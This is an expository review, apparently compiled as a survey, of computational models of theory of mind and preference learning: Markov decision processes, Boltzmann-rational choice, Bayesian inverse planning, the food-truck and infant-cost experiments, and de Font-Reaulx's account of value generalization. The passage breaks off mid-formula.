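# Computational models of theory of mind and their use in learning human preferences

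## Theory of mind and the formal description of an agent

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. For example, someone who sees a woman rummage in her handbag will suppose that she wants something, probably her phone, and thinks it is in there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives this example, calls such reasoning common-sense belief-desire psychology. Given a person's beliefs and desires, computational models of theory of mind can predict what the person will probably do. Given the person's actions, they can infer what he or she probably believed and wanted. Psychologists build such models to explain human judgement. Engineers use similar models to build machines that infer what people want from their actions, the objectives they write down, or the choices they make when asked to compare options.

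The phrase "theory of mind" dates from 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff published an article asking whether chimpanzees have one. The word "theory" fits because nobody can see a belief, so an observer has to suppose that an agent holds one and use it to predict what the agent will do.

Developmental psychologists test for theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In the version that Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this must predict where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and the child needs to consider both Sally's desire (she wants the marble) and her belief (she thinks it is where she left it) to work that out. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Ann had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of belief could still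 answer correctly by pointing to where the marble is.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first such task in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it to test children with autism (Bloom and German, 2000). Younger children consistently choose the place where the object really is, while older ones choose the place where the character left it. This change typically comes in the preschool years in every country studied, according to the Open Encyclopedia. Some researchers claim that infants already understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict, and most of the field still thinks children develop this understanding in the preschool years. Bloom and German also point out that a three-year-old might fail the task for reasons that have little to do with the concept of belief, since the child has to follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally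 could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations.

Researchers also disagree about how people arrive at the answer. Langley and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, describe two positions. According to the "theory-theory", people apply something like a set of rules or a causal model of how minds work. According to simulation theory, they put themselves in Sally's place and draw on their own motives and reasoning. The computational models combine elements of both, since they contain an explicit account of how beliefs and desires lead to action and make predictions by running it.

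### Belief, desire, intention, preference and values

A belief represents how things are, and it can be wrong. A desire represents how someone would like things to be, and it can concern anything, including matters the person cannot control, such as world peace. An intention is narrower than a desire because it is a decision to do something oneself.

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how ordinary people distinguish the two. In a sample from American newspapers and magazines, what followed the verbs "intend", "plan" and "decide" concerned the agent's own conduct or situation in 98 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". They also asked students to fill in missing verbs in sentences, including one about a man, Carl, and a large charity donation. When the text first gave his reason for donating, 97 per cent of the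 students chose a verb of intention. When it went on to say that he knew little about charities, which suggested he was still thinking it over, only 43 per cent did, though the donation was the same. People seem to treat desires as inputs to reasoning and intentions as its results, and they also look for commitment when attributing an intention. Bratman (1987) offers a philosophical counterpart, in which intentions are elements of partial plans that organise what a person does over time.

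Unlike a desire, a preference involves a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferring X to Y as a subjective comparative evaluation. Someone can prefer a filling to an extraction while desiring neither. Hausman argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) that preferences in economics are and should be *total* comparisons, which take in everything the person considers relevant. A utility function represents preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

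A preference is also different from a choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, which would remove any need to refer to mental states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most economists did not go that far. Hausman calls the revealed-preference approach untenable and holds that the theory of rational choice is a reformulation of everyday psychology. Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma have each challenged him on these points. If Hausman is right, the economist's utility function and the child's answer about Sally rest on the same way of explaining people.

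Values are what a person cares about, such as health, honesty or their children's well-being. They tend to be more general and longer-lasting than a desire for a particular orange. In Malle and Knobe's sketch of the everyday view, general beliefs, desires and values feed into reasoning, which produces an intention, and the intention leads to the action, the only step an observer sees.

### States, actions and rewards

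To calculate with any of this, a modeller needs a formal description of an agent in a world. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which comes from the mathematics of planning and underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with how an agent can act so as to collect as much reward as possible. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, set it out, its main parts are these:

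- a set of states, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which scores each action in each state.

There is also a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

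The value function V gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. (It has nothing to do with values in the sense of what a person cares about, and the shared word is unfortunate.) Under a policy π it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an orange has utility 5, each step costs 1, and γ is 1, which causes no problem when the walk ends. One step away from the orange, the value is 5 − 1 = 4. Two steps away, it is −1 + 4 = 3, and three steps away, it is 2. Planning methods compute values backwards from the goal in this way. The related quantity Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

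In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent knows which state it is in. Sally does not, so modeling her requires a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent holds a probability distribution over states and updates it with each observation. Before she leaves, Sally puts nearly all her probability on "marble in basket". Ann then moves the marble to the box, but Sally does not see this, so her distribution stays the same. Looking in the basket therefore has the higher expected reward under her distribution, and the model predicts that she will look there. The probability shifts to the box only when she lifts the basket's cover and finds nothing.

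This representation of belief may be too complete. In *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger (2019) observes that such a distribution covers every possible state of the world, whereas people attribute only a few specific beliefs at a time. Someone who sees a woman sip from a coffee cup and spit out the drink infers that she did not know the cup held leftover wine, but does not consider whether she knows the speed of sound. He suggests that people assume others share most of their own beliefs, and then infer only the differences that matter.

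Researchers agree less on how to represent desire. Ruiz-Serra and Harré treat rewards as representing desires, but Jara-Ettinger notes that modellers have variously interpreted the reward function as a person's goals, desires or intentions in a particular context. Reward functions can also obscure how preferences are structured. A person may like coffee with sugar but dislike either alone, or want coffee only after a meal. A list of numbers, one per situation, can record these facts, but it doesn't show where the rewards come from or what the person will want in a café with a different menu.

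### Choice with errors

A *forward model* predicts what people will do given their beliefs, goals and desires (Ho and Griffiths, 2021, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*). The simplest forward model assumes that people always take the best action, so it cannot account for mistakes. If someone known to like apples once picks up an orange by mistake, the model gives that event probability zero, and an observer who trusted the model would have to conclude that the person never liked apples.

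Most of the models therefore use Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better options are likelier but errors occur:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference between the options' totals. If β is 1, the better option has a probability of 0.73 when its total is higher by 1 and 0.993 when it is higher by 5.

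Ruiz-Serra and Harré justify the exponential by the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the choice probabilities with a given average Q, the exponential ones are the most spread out, so using them requires the fewest assumptions beyond that average. They interpret β (which they write as α) as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the agent. This argument is not evidence about how people choose. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of human rationality is false, because psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented since the 1970s how people's decisions violate its axioms. Boltzmann choice relaxes the assumption only by allowing random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, so it does not fit a person who errs in the same direction every time.

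### An apple, an orange and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the forward model round. For a hypothesis h about what someone wants and an observed action a:

P(h | a) = P(a | h) P(h) / Σ P(a | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(a | h) is the likelihood, which the forward model supplies. The sum runs over all candidate hypotheses h′, and the result is the posterior. When the forward model is a model of planning, the procedure is called *inverse planning*.

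For example, a person stands one step from an apple and three steps from an orange. Each step lowers the person's utility by 1, and β is 1. The observer starts with three equally likely hypotheses about how much the person likes each fruit, and treats the walk as a single choice between two destinations. The person walks to the orange.

| Utility of (apple, orange) | Apple minus walk | Orange minus walk | Probability of walking to the orange | Posterior |
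|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 4 | −1 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| (5, 5) | 4 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.14 |
| (2, 5) | 1 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.85 |

The fourth column comes from the Boltzmann formula. In the second row, for instance, it is exp(2) / (exp(4) + exp(2)), or 0.119. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and each posterior is the row's likelihood divided by 0.857, the sum of all three likelihoods.

Much of the information comes from the distances. The person passed up a nearby apple and walked two extra steps, which someone who likes both fruits equally would seldom do. If the person had taken the apple, the posteriors would have been 0.46, 0.41 and 0.13, and the observer could hardly have told whether the person prefers apples or likes both equally and took the closer fruit.

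The answer also depends on what the observer assumes about the walker's reliability and beliefs. If β is 3, the same walk to the orange raises the probability of the third hypothesis to 0.997, because such a reliable chooser would almost never go there by mistake. If β is 0, the walk is no evidence, and every hypothesis stays at one third. Suppose the walker wrongly thinks that someone has eaten the apple, and the observer knows this. The walker's options are then to fetch the orange or to stay put, which is worth 0, and the posteriors become 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43. The walk still shows a liking for oranges, but it is no longer evidence about apples. An observer who overlooked the false belief would infer a preference that may not exist.

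### Psychologists and engineers

Two groups of researchers developed this calculation for different purposes. Psychologists wanted to know how people infer what others think and want. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) took methods of rational planning from artificial intelligence, inverted them with probability theory, and compared the output with the judgements of people who watched a figure walk among food trucks. Engineers wanted an alternative to writing reward functions by hand, which is difficult and invites mistakes and omissions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this alternative inverse reinforcement learning, and Ruiz-Serra and Harré quote his statement of the task: given measurements of an agent's behaviour, its sensory inputs if needed and a model of its environment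 if available, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. A family of algorithms for this task followed, many of them developed without human psychology in mind. Both groups assume a model of how wants lead to choices and then invert it, a parallel that Jara-Ettinger's paper made explicit.

Psychologists, however, judge the inference by whether it matches human judgement, while engineers judge it by whether it is correct. If most onlookers would put the probability that the walker prefers oranges at 0.6 and the calculation gives 0.85, the psychologist's model needs work, whatever the walker really likes. For the engineer, matching the onlookers is no help if they all make the same mistake. The two tests can favour different models, since Jara-Ettinger suggests that human theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people make choices. He also sees differences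 between people as the greatest challenge to the parallel between theory of mind and inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning has mostly assumed that everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way, but people use what they know about the particular person. Someone waiting in a coffee shop for a scatterbrained friend, for example, might reasonably suspect that the friend is sitting in the café's other branch.

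## Inferring what others believe and want from what they do

The person who walked past an apple to fetch an orange made one choice, and the observer already knew what that person believed. Observers usually see a series of movements and have to infer the beliefs too. Psychologists approached this problem in stages, starting with goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) modelled animated figures moving through mazes. Each step carries a penalty, which is √2 times as large for a diagonal step as for a straight one, until the figure reaches its goal. The figure chooses its steps by the Boltzmann formula, and the observer inverts the formula to find how probable each goal is.

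This model does not represent beliefs separately, because it assumes the figure knows the whole maze. The simplification comes from the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, who argued that infants take a "teleological stance", in which they consider only the surroundings, the goal and the action, and expect the action to reach the goal efficiently. An observer who reasons this way can understand much behaviour, but will wrongly expect Sally to look in the box.

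### The student and the food trucks

To bring in beliefs, Baker and colleagues used a scenario in which a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican best and Lebanese least, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck. The Mexican truck never appears, so a rule such as "people want what they walk towards" cannot produce this judgement.

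The model, Bayesian theory of mind, describes the student as a rational agent who perceives, updates his beliefs and plans. Perception is a matter of geometry, since he sees whatever lies in a straight line from where he stands. For the updating, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, an earlier version of the work, give this formula:

b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) b_{t−1}(y)

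Here y is a possible arrangement of trucks, x_t is the student's position at time t, o_t is what he sees from there, and b_t(y) is the probability he gives to the arrangement. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.6 that the Mexican truck is in the far spot, 0.3 that the Lebanese truck is there, and 0.1 that the spot is empty. While the building blocks his view, he would see the same thing under all three arrangements, so his beliefs don't change. Once he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, nearly all the probability moves to the only arrangement that puts it there.

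In planning, the value of eating at a truck is its reward minus 1 for each step walked. If the Korean truck is worth 50 to him and stands 5 steps away, going straight there is worth 45. The far spot is 15 steps away, and if he finds nothing he likes there and comes back, he walks 35 steps before he eats. If Mexican food is worth 100 to him, the detour is worthwhile whenever he thinks the chance of finding it is above 0.43. If it is worth 80, he needs a chance above 0.6, and if it is worth 60, he only breaks even when he is certain of finding it. The detour is therefore evidence about a combination of belief and desire. A moderate liking and a confident belief explain it about as well as a strong liking and a doubtful belief, so the observer has to infer both together.

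For a single look followed by a single action, Baker and colleagues write the observer's posterior as a product of four factors:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D is what the student wants, P is what he sees (his percept), and S is the situation, meaning where he and the trucks are. B covers both his belief before the look, B₀, and his belief after it, B₁. Read from right to left, the factors follow the order of events:

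- Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior. In the experiments it is roughly uniform, so the student could want any truck to any degree and expect anything in the far spot.
- Pr(P | S) is the probability of his seeing P from where he stands. It gives almost no weight to the idea that he saw the Lebanese truck through the building.
- Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the belief update. It excludes a student who sees the Lebanese truck and goes on thinking that the Mexican one is there.
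- Pr(A | B₁, D) is the planning step, Boltzmann-rational choice again. It gives little weight to any combination of belief and desire that would make the walk a waste of effort.

The full model repeats the calculation along the whole path, with desires fixed and beliefs changing. When the student passes the Korean truck, the hypotheses on which Korean is his favourite lose most of their probability. He must want something else and think that he has a fair chance of finding it. When he turns away from the Lebanese truck, only the Mexican one is left to explain the trip. This also tells the observer what he expected at the start, before he had taken a step. (An onlooker close enough to see his face fall would have further evidence, which this model does not use.)

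### How closely the model matched people

Baker and colleagues tested the model on 16 people from an MIT subject pool. Each watched short animations that varied the buildings, trucks, starting point and path. After each animation, they rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online could not see the trucks and had to infer their locations from the student's path.

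The researchers compared the full model with three alternatives. TrueBelief assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic does not represent mental states, and predicts ratings from cues such as movement towards or away from a truck. To avoid unfairly favouring alternatives with many adjustable parameters, the researchers fitted each model to a random part of the scenarios and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100,000 times. The table gives the median correlations between the models' predictions and people's average ratings.

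| Model | Desires, experiment 1 | Beliefs, experiment 1 | Truck locations, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs or costs from the model worsens its predictions about both desires and beliefs, as one would expect if people infer the two together. The 2011 paper adds a version in which the student never updates his beliefs. It scored 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, against 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model on the same scenarios. The two papers seem to report a single experiment, since they describe the same number and mix of participants, including one man excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. The earlier figures are therefore not an independent confirmation.

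MotionHeuristic, which uses only a handful of movement cues, predicted what people thought the student believed as well as the full model of perception, belief updating and planning did. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within either, and that it predicted desire ratings worse than any other model. Both points are fair, but the belief ratings from this experiment cannot by themselves show that people invert a model of planning. The better argument is that one model with a single set of assumptions accounted for both belief and desire ratings.

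The score of 0.91 for desires also needs qualifying, because the 73 scenarios fall into only seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios no longer tracked the desire ratings (the partial correlation was 0.066). Its success with desires therefore amounts to predicting the ratings for about seven types of scenario rather than 73 separate ones. For beliefs, the partial correlation was 0.28, so the model still captured some of the variation within types. It also correctly predicted that small changes in layout would matter more for beliefs than for desires.

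The experiment originally had 78 scenarios, but Baker and colleagues analysed only 73 in 2017. They left out five in which the student started on the right and went round the building to the left, because the way round to the right was always shorter and no belief or desire could make the longer route sensible. Participants had rated these five scenarios like all the others, however, and the five account for most of the largest gaps between model and people in Baker and colleagues' 2011 paper. People evidently form judgements about a walker who takes a pointless detour, and a theory of how people judge others' actions should eventually explain them.

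Beliefs were consistently harder to predict than desires. The 2011 paper suggests that this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, reaching for a glass plainly shows that a person wants it, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

The second experiment used the model to infer where the carts were from the student's movements, a task it was not designed for. The student now likes Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and looks for the best cart that is open. The Afghani and Burmese carts may be closed. The three carts can be placed in six ways, with four combinations of open and closed, which gives 24 possible worlds. In one scenario the student first sees the north spot, walks on to look at the west, and comes back to eat at the north. People overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in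 the west and the Colombian cart in the east, and the model agreed. The Afghani cart must have been closed, or he would have stayed there.

A longer path can make the answer less certain. If the student looks north, then west, then east, and returns to the west, he may have found the Burmese cart in the west and a closed Afghani cart in the east. He may just as easily have found both of those carts closed and settled for Colombian food in the west. In such cases, both people's ratings and the model's were spread across the possibilities. MotionHeuristic reached only 0.61, even though it was refitted with 48 weights, up from 10 in the first experiment. These results are stronger evidence for the theory than the belief ratings, because participants had to infer what the student saw from his movements, and then use that to infer where the carts were and which were open.

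### Costs and rewards together

Much of what people infer depends on how much trouble someone takes. Jara-Ettinger and others named this reasoning the naive utility calculus, and Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, set out its assumptions. An agent acts to maximise utility. Utility separates into the reward of the goal state S and the cost of the action A:

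U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

The cost depends on the agent and the situation, since a wall that is easy for one person is hard for another. An observer who sees the action can then infer rewards and costs jointly by Bayes' rule:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) P(R, C)

Liu and colleagues tested whether infants reason this way before they can walk or jump. They showed 80 ten-month-olds films in which a circle approached or declined to approach two other shapes. In the first experiment, a barrier fell in the circle's path. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but refused a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a high one. By the equation, the reward of reaching the square lies between the costs of the low and medium jumps, and that of reaching the triangle lies between the costs of the medium and high jumps, so the triangle must be worth more to the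 circle. Counting successes would not give this answer, because the circle reached each shape equally often, and the jumps all took the same time.

The infants then saw the circle between the two shapes on level ground, where either was equally easy to reach. They looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. Developmental psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected it to choose the triangle. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with ramps of different steepness (30.9 seconds against 27.1) and trenches of different widths (23.1 against 17.5). Effort could explain all three results, but no single visible feature, such as height, path length or speed, could. They also compared computer models on these and earlier infant studies, and only the one with abstract variables for both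 cost and reward accounted for every finding.

The effect in each experiment is modest, with a confidence interval that comes close to zero, so the argument depends on the effect having appeared three times. The films show only physical effort, so they do not test whether infants also weigh risk or mental effort. They also do not require the infants to attribute beliefs, since nothing hides the shapes from the circle. The result fits the teleological stance, with degrees of reward added, as well as it fits a full theory of mind.

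A single action often doesn't show whether a person prefers what they chose or was avoiding the effort of getting the alternative. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen give the example of Janice, who takes tea while the coffee is on a high shelf. She may prefer tea, or she may dislike climbing. The next day she uses a stool to reach the tea, while the coffee is higher still, which makes a preference for tea somewhat more likely. On the third day both jars are within easy reach and she takes the coffee, which suggests that her earlier choices reflected a reluctance to climb.

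Their model handles such a sequence by using the posterior from each observation as the prior for the next. To test it, they showed people a robot that moved to one of two charging stations, five times in each of eight tasks, and asked which station it preferred. The model accounted for 78 per cent of the variance in the average ratings without being fitted to the data, though its inferences were more cautious than people's. Only ten people took part, a small sample even for a task on which the researchers expected everyone to agree.

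### Preferences from choices

The same reasoning applies to a person's choice from a menu. Suppose Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If hers was also the only box with a cookie, she may have chosen it for the cookie. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) models this inference by adding up the utilities of the items in each option, applying the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, and inverting it to infer preferences from the choice.

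In a small worked example, every item has a utility of 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so an unknown item X has an expected utility of 1.40. If someone picks X over one other item, its expected utility rises to 1.51. If they pick X over two other items, each offered separately, it rises to 1.56, because they preferred X to more alternatives. If they pick X and A together over B alone, it rises only to 1.45, because they may have wanted A. If every option includes X, it stays at 1.40, because they would have got X whatever they chose.

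In their first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 such choices. For half of the students, the items were sweets, and they ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. The other half read about people choosing between sets of electric shocks, and ranked the choices by how well each person seemed to tolerate shock X. The rank correlation between the model and the average human ranking was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks.

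The researchers also tested a known shortcut, in which the observer considers only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best and ignores how likely it would be otherwise. It did very badly, with a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. Someone offered only one bag will take it regardless of preference, so people rightly see that choice as worthless evidence of what the person likes, but under the shortcut it counts as excellent evidence.

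People may instead go by features of the choice, such as how many items the person took or turned down. Jern and colleagues fitted weights to ten such features. All ten together did worse than the inverse model for sweets, but two were enough to beat it for shocks. When tested on choices left out of the fitting, the features did worse than the inverse model in both conditions, though a more careful fitting method brought them to 0.88 for shocks, very near the model's 0.90. For 21 of the 39 individuals in the shock condition, a single feature described their judgments better than the model did, but the feature varied from person to person. Some people seem to fall back on rules of thumb when the question is unfamiliar, as comparing electric shocks is for most people.

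The second experiment returned to a puzzle from 1974, when the psychologist Darren Newtson had two intuitive principles but no way to settle conflicts between them. The first is that an observer learns more about how much someone values X when the chosen option contains little else. The second is that the observer learns more when the person turned down many other things. In one case, Lee takes X and A and turns down two bags with two sweets each, while Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single sweets. The first principle favours Rachel and the second favours Lee. The inverse model slightly favours Rachel: with utilities of 1 and 2 and the priors above, the probability that X is worth 2 is 0.556 for her and 0.545 for him. The 20 people who judged this pair also leaned towards Rachel, as Newtson's participants had.

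These experiments provide less evidence about the forward model people have in mind. Jern and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann formula with two other standard choice rules, and for sweets the correlation barely changed (0.97 and 0.96). In their third experiment, they found that people do not expect others to choose the best option every time. So people allow for error when they interpret a choice, but rankings like these cannot show exactly what pattern of error they assume.

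### What I think you think

All the models so far describe an observer thinking about an agent, but in many situations the agent also thinks about the observer. Suppose Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Ann move the marble from the basket to the box, and Ann does not notice her. Ann will expect Sally to look in the basket, because Ann has a false belief about what Sally believes. A model of Ann needs a probability distribution over the marble's location and another over Sally's distribution.

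Researchers organise such *recursive models* by levels. A level-0 agent plans without considering other minds, a level-1 agent models a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent models a level-1 agent, and so on. Baker and colleagues place their observer at level 1, watching a student at level 0. In a chase, a level-0 runner heads for the nearer of two exits, a level-1 pursuer waits there, a level-2 runner goes to the farther exit, and a level-3 pursuer waits at that one. The levels can continue indefinitely, so the modeller has to choose a depth or infer it from behaviour.

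The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with each level of recursion, even with one marble and two hiding places. If Sally's confidence that the marble is in the basket can take any value from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, she has eleven possible beliefs. Ann's belief about Sally's belief spreads probability over those eleven, and if those probabilities also move in steps of a tenth, Ann has 184,756 possible beliefs. The number of beliefs a third person could hold about Ann's belief, on the same scale, has 47 digits. A practical model therefore has to cut off the recursion early or consider only a few candidate beliefs at each level.

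Language lets people describe more complex thoughts than any in the food-truck scenarios. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who finds the morning star lovely, but less lovely than the evening star, and far less lovely than Julie would like him to find her. They call it an open question whether models like theirs can represent such beliefs.

### Is this how people do it?

Even without recursion, the calculation takes a lot of computation. In the 2011 version by Baker and colleagues, each of the three trucks can have seven possible rewards, so the computer has to solve a separate planning problem for each of 343 combinations. Planning under partial information is itself intractable in general, meaning that large enough problems can require more computation than any computer can do. It seems unlikely that an onlooker does all this in the second or two it takes to understand why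 the student turned round.

The standard reply draws on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. Baker and colleagues present their theory as an account of the first, claiming that people's conclusions match those of a joint inference about beliefs and desires, whatever procedure produces them. For example, an onlooker might begin with no view about the student's beliefs, infer his desires from his whole path, and then use those desires to infer what he must have believed. Approximate planning methods can also handle problems with millions of states, and some recent systems use language models for part of the computation.

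The reply answers the objection that the calculation is impossible, but it limits what the experiments can show, because ratings that agree with exact inference would also agree with any good approximation to it. To learn what people actually do, researchers need cases in which a particular shortcut gives a different answer from the full calculation. Baker and colleagues name testing such procedures as future work.

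Cue-based theories are one proposal about how people make these inferences. Two good results support them, the belief ratings in the first food-truck experiment and the rankings of electric shocks, but somebody has to supply new cues and weights for each task. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger studied cases with no movement to take cues from. For example, people infer from a chewed pencil that someone was anxious, or from an open door that someone left in a hurry. Their model reconstructs the likely actions from such traces and then infers the mental states. It fitted people's judgements better than a simple cue-based account, but this does not rule out a richer one, such as a neural network trained on many examples. People may well use learned cues in familiar situations and reason about plans when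 cues are unavailable, which would be compatible with both sets of results.

### Observers who allow for limited planners

The models also assume that the observed person plans well, apart from random slips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that in many experiments people do not maximise expected utility. They suggest that people may be nearly optimal at walking to food because it is an ancient task, and that in other tasks observers may overestimate how rational others are. This is a good defence of a theory of human judgement, but a machine that made the same assumption would get people's preferences wrong whenever they planned badly.

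The alternative is to build the limits into the forward model. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this in 2020 for *online goal inference*, updating the probability of each goal as the actions come in. Their agent searches for a partial plan on a limited budget, carries it out, and plans again. An observer with this forward model can make sense of someone who sets off down a dead end and doubles back, because a planner who looks only a few steps ahead will sometimes do that while pursuing an ordinary goal. This approach also reduces the observer's computation, since each new action only requires extending the plans already under consideration. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their agent as boundedly optimal, doing the best it can with limited knowledge and processing power, although their robot experiment did not vary those limits.

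Observers have limits too, and watching someone takes time. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked when watching is worthwhile. They adapted a game of doors, keys and gems from Zhi-Xuan's work into a treasure hunt. The player has to reach a particular chest, which may be behind a red or blue barrier. To pass a barrier, the player needs an amulet of the same colour, which only one wizard of that colour has. A computer-controlled character knows where the amulets are but may be looking for a different chest. On each turn, the player can either watch this character take one step at a low cost or move at a higher cost.

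The model infers the character's goal from the steps so far and simulates where it will go next. It then estimates how much that information would shorten the player's own route. The player should watch only if doing so saves more than it uses up. Across 54 versions of the game with 222 participants, the number of steps the model watched correlated with the number people watched at 0.83. This is about as high as the data allow, since two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.80. Versions of the model that could not infer goals, or that never compared watching with exploring, fitted the data poorly.

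People watched slightly longer than the model did. Ying and colleagues suggest that the participants were allowing for a mistake in the character's last step. In one game, the character turned towards a chest that required nothing the player needed, and people stopped watching after 3.88 steps on average, compared with 3 for the model. An observer who could not infer the character's goal would have had to follow it all the way to its chest.

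## Valuing events that have not happened

The models described so far infer what people want from their actions, such as walking past one food truck to look for another. But many things people care about never come up in their behaviour. Hardly anyone has had to deal with a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, yet it is easy to predict that they would object to one. People also think about events that never happened when they judge the ones that did. Someone who regrets buying a car is comparing it with the one he turned down.

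### The value generalization problem

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the problem of predicting a person's values from limited evidence. He represents each value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. People can therefore have values about things they have never thought of. A machine that has learned exactly how someone feels about tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise may still be wrong about everything else, because many different sets of values are consistent with those three judgments.

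Predicting how people would value events that have not happened matters more as a machine gains more influence. A program that chooses the next song only needs to model people's taste in songs, but a more powerful one would need to predict how they would value new technologies and unprecedented catastrophes.

Statistics can help with part of the problem. For example, Spotify can predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from what that person has played before and what other people like. De Font-Reaulx argues that this approach will not work everywhere, because much of what people value depends on personal circumstances that few others share, and because there are no data on events that have never happened.

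His own solution starts from the fact that people make these predictions easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten the cousin's health. Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning people hold them for the sake of something else. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. Conversely, an observer who sees her get a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she wants to avoid flu.

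De Font-Reaulx argues from examples and neuroscience, and offers no experiment on whether people infer one value from another. *Theory of mind on demand* provides some evidence that they do. Its participants gave reasons for what they thought about people they knew. One said that their mother intended "to be a good wife", citing what she did and how important it was to her. People may not have reached their conclusions through the reasons they give, but they evidently find this kind of reasoning natural.

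### What a vaccination is worth

De Font-Reaulx's formula adds the worth an outcome o has in itself to the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic worth of o, and the sum runs over the outcomes x₁ to xₙ that o affects. The impact on an outcome x is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)]

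The sign ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. The expression simplifies to

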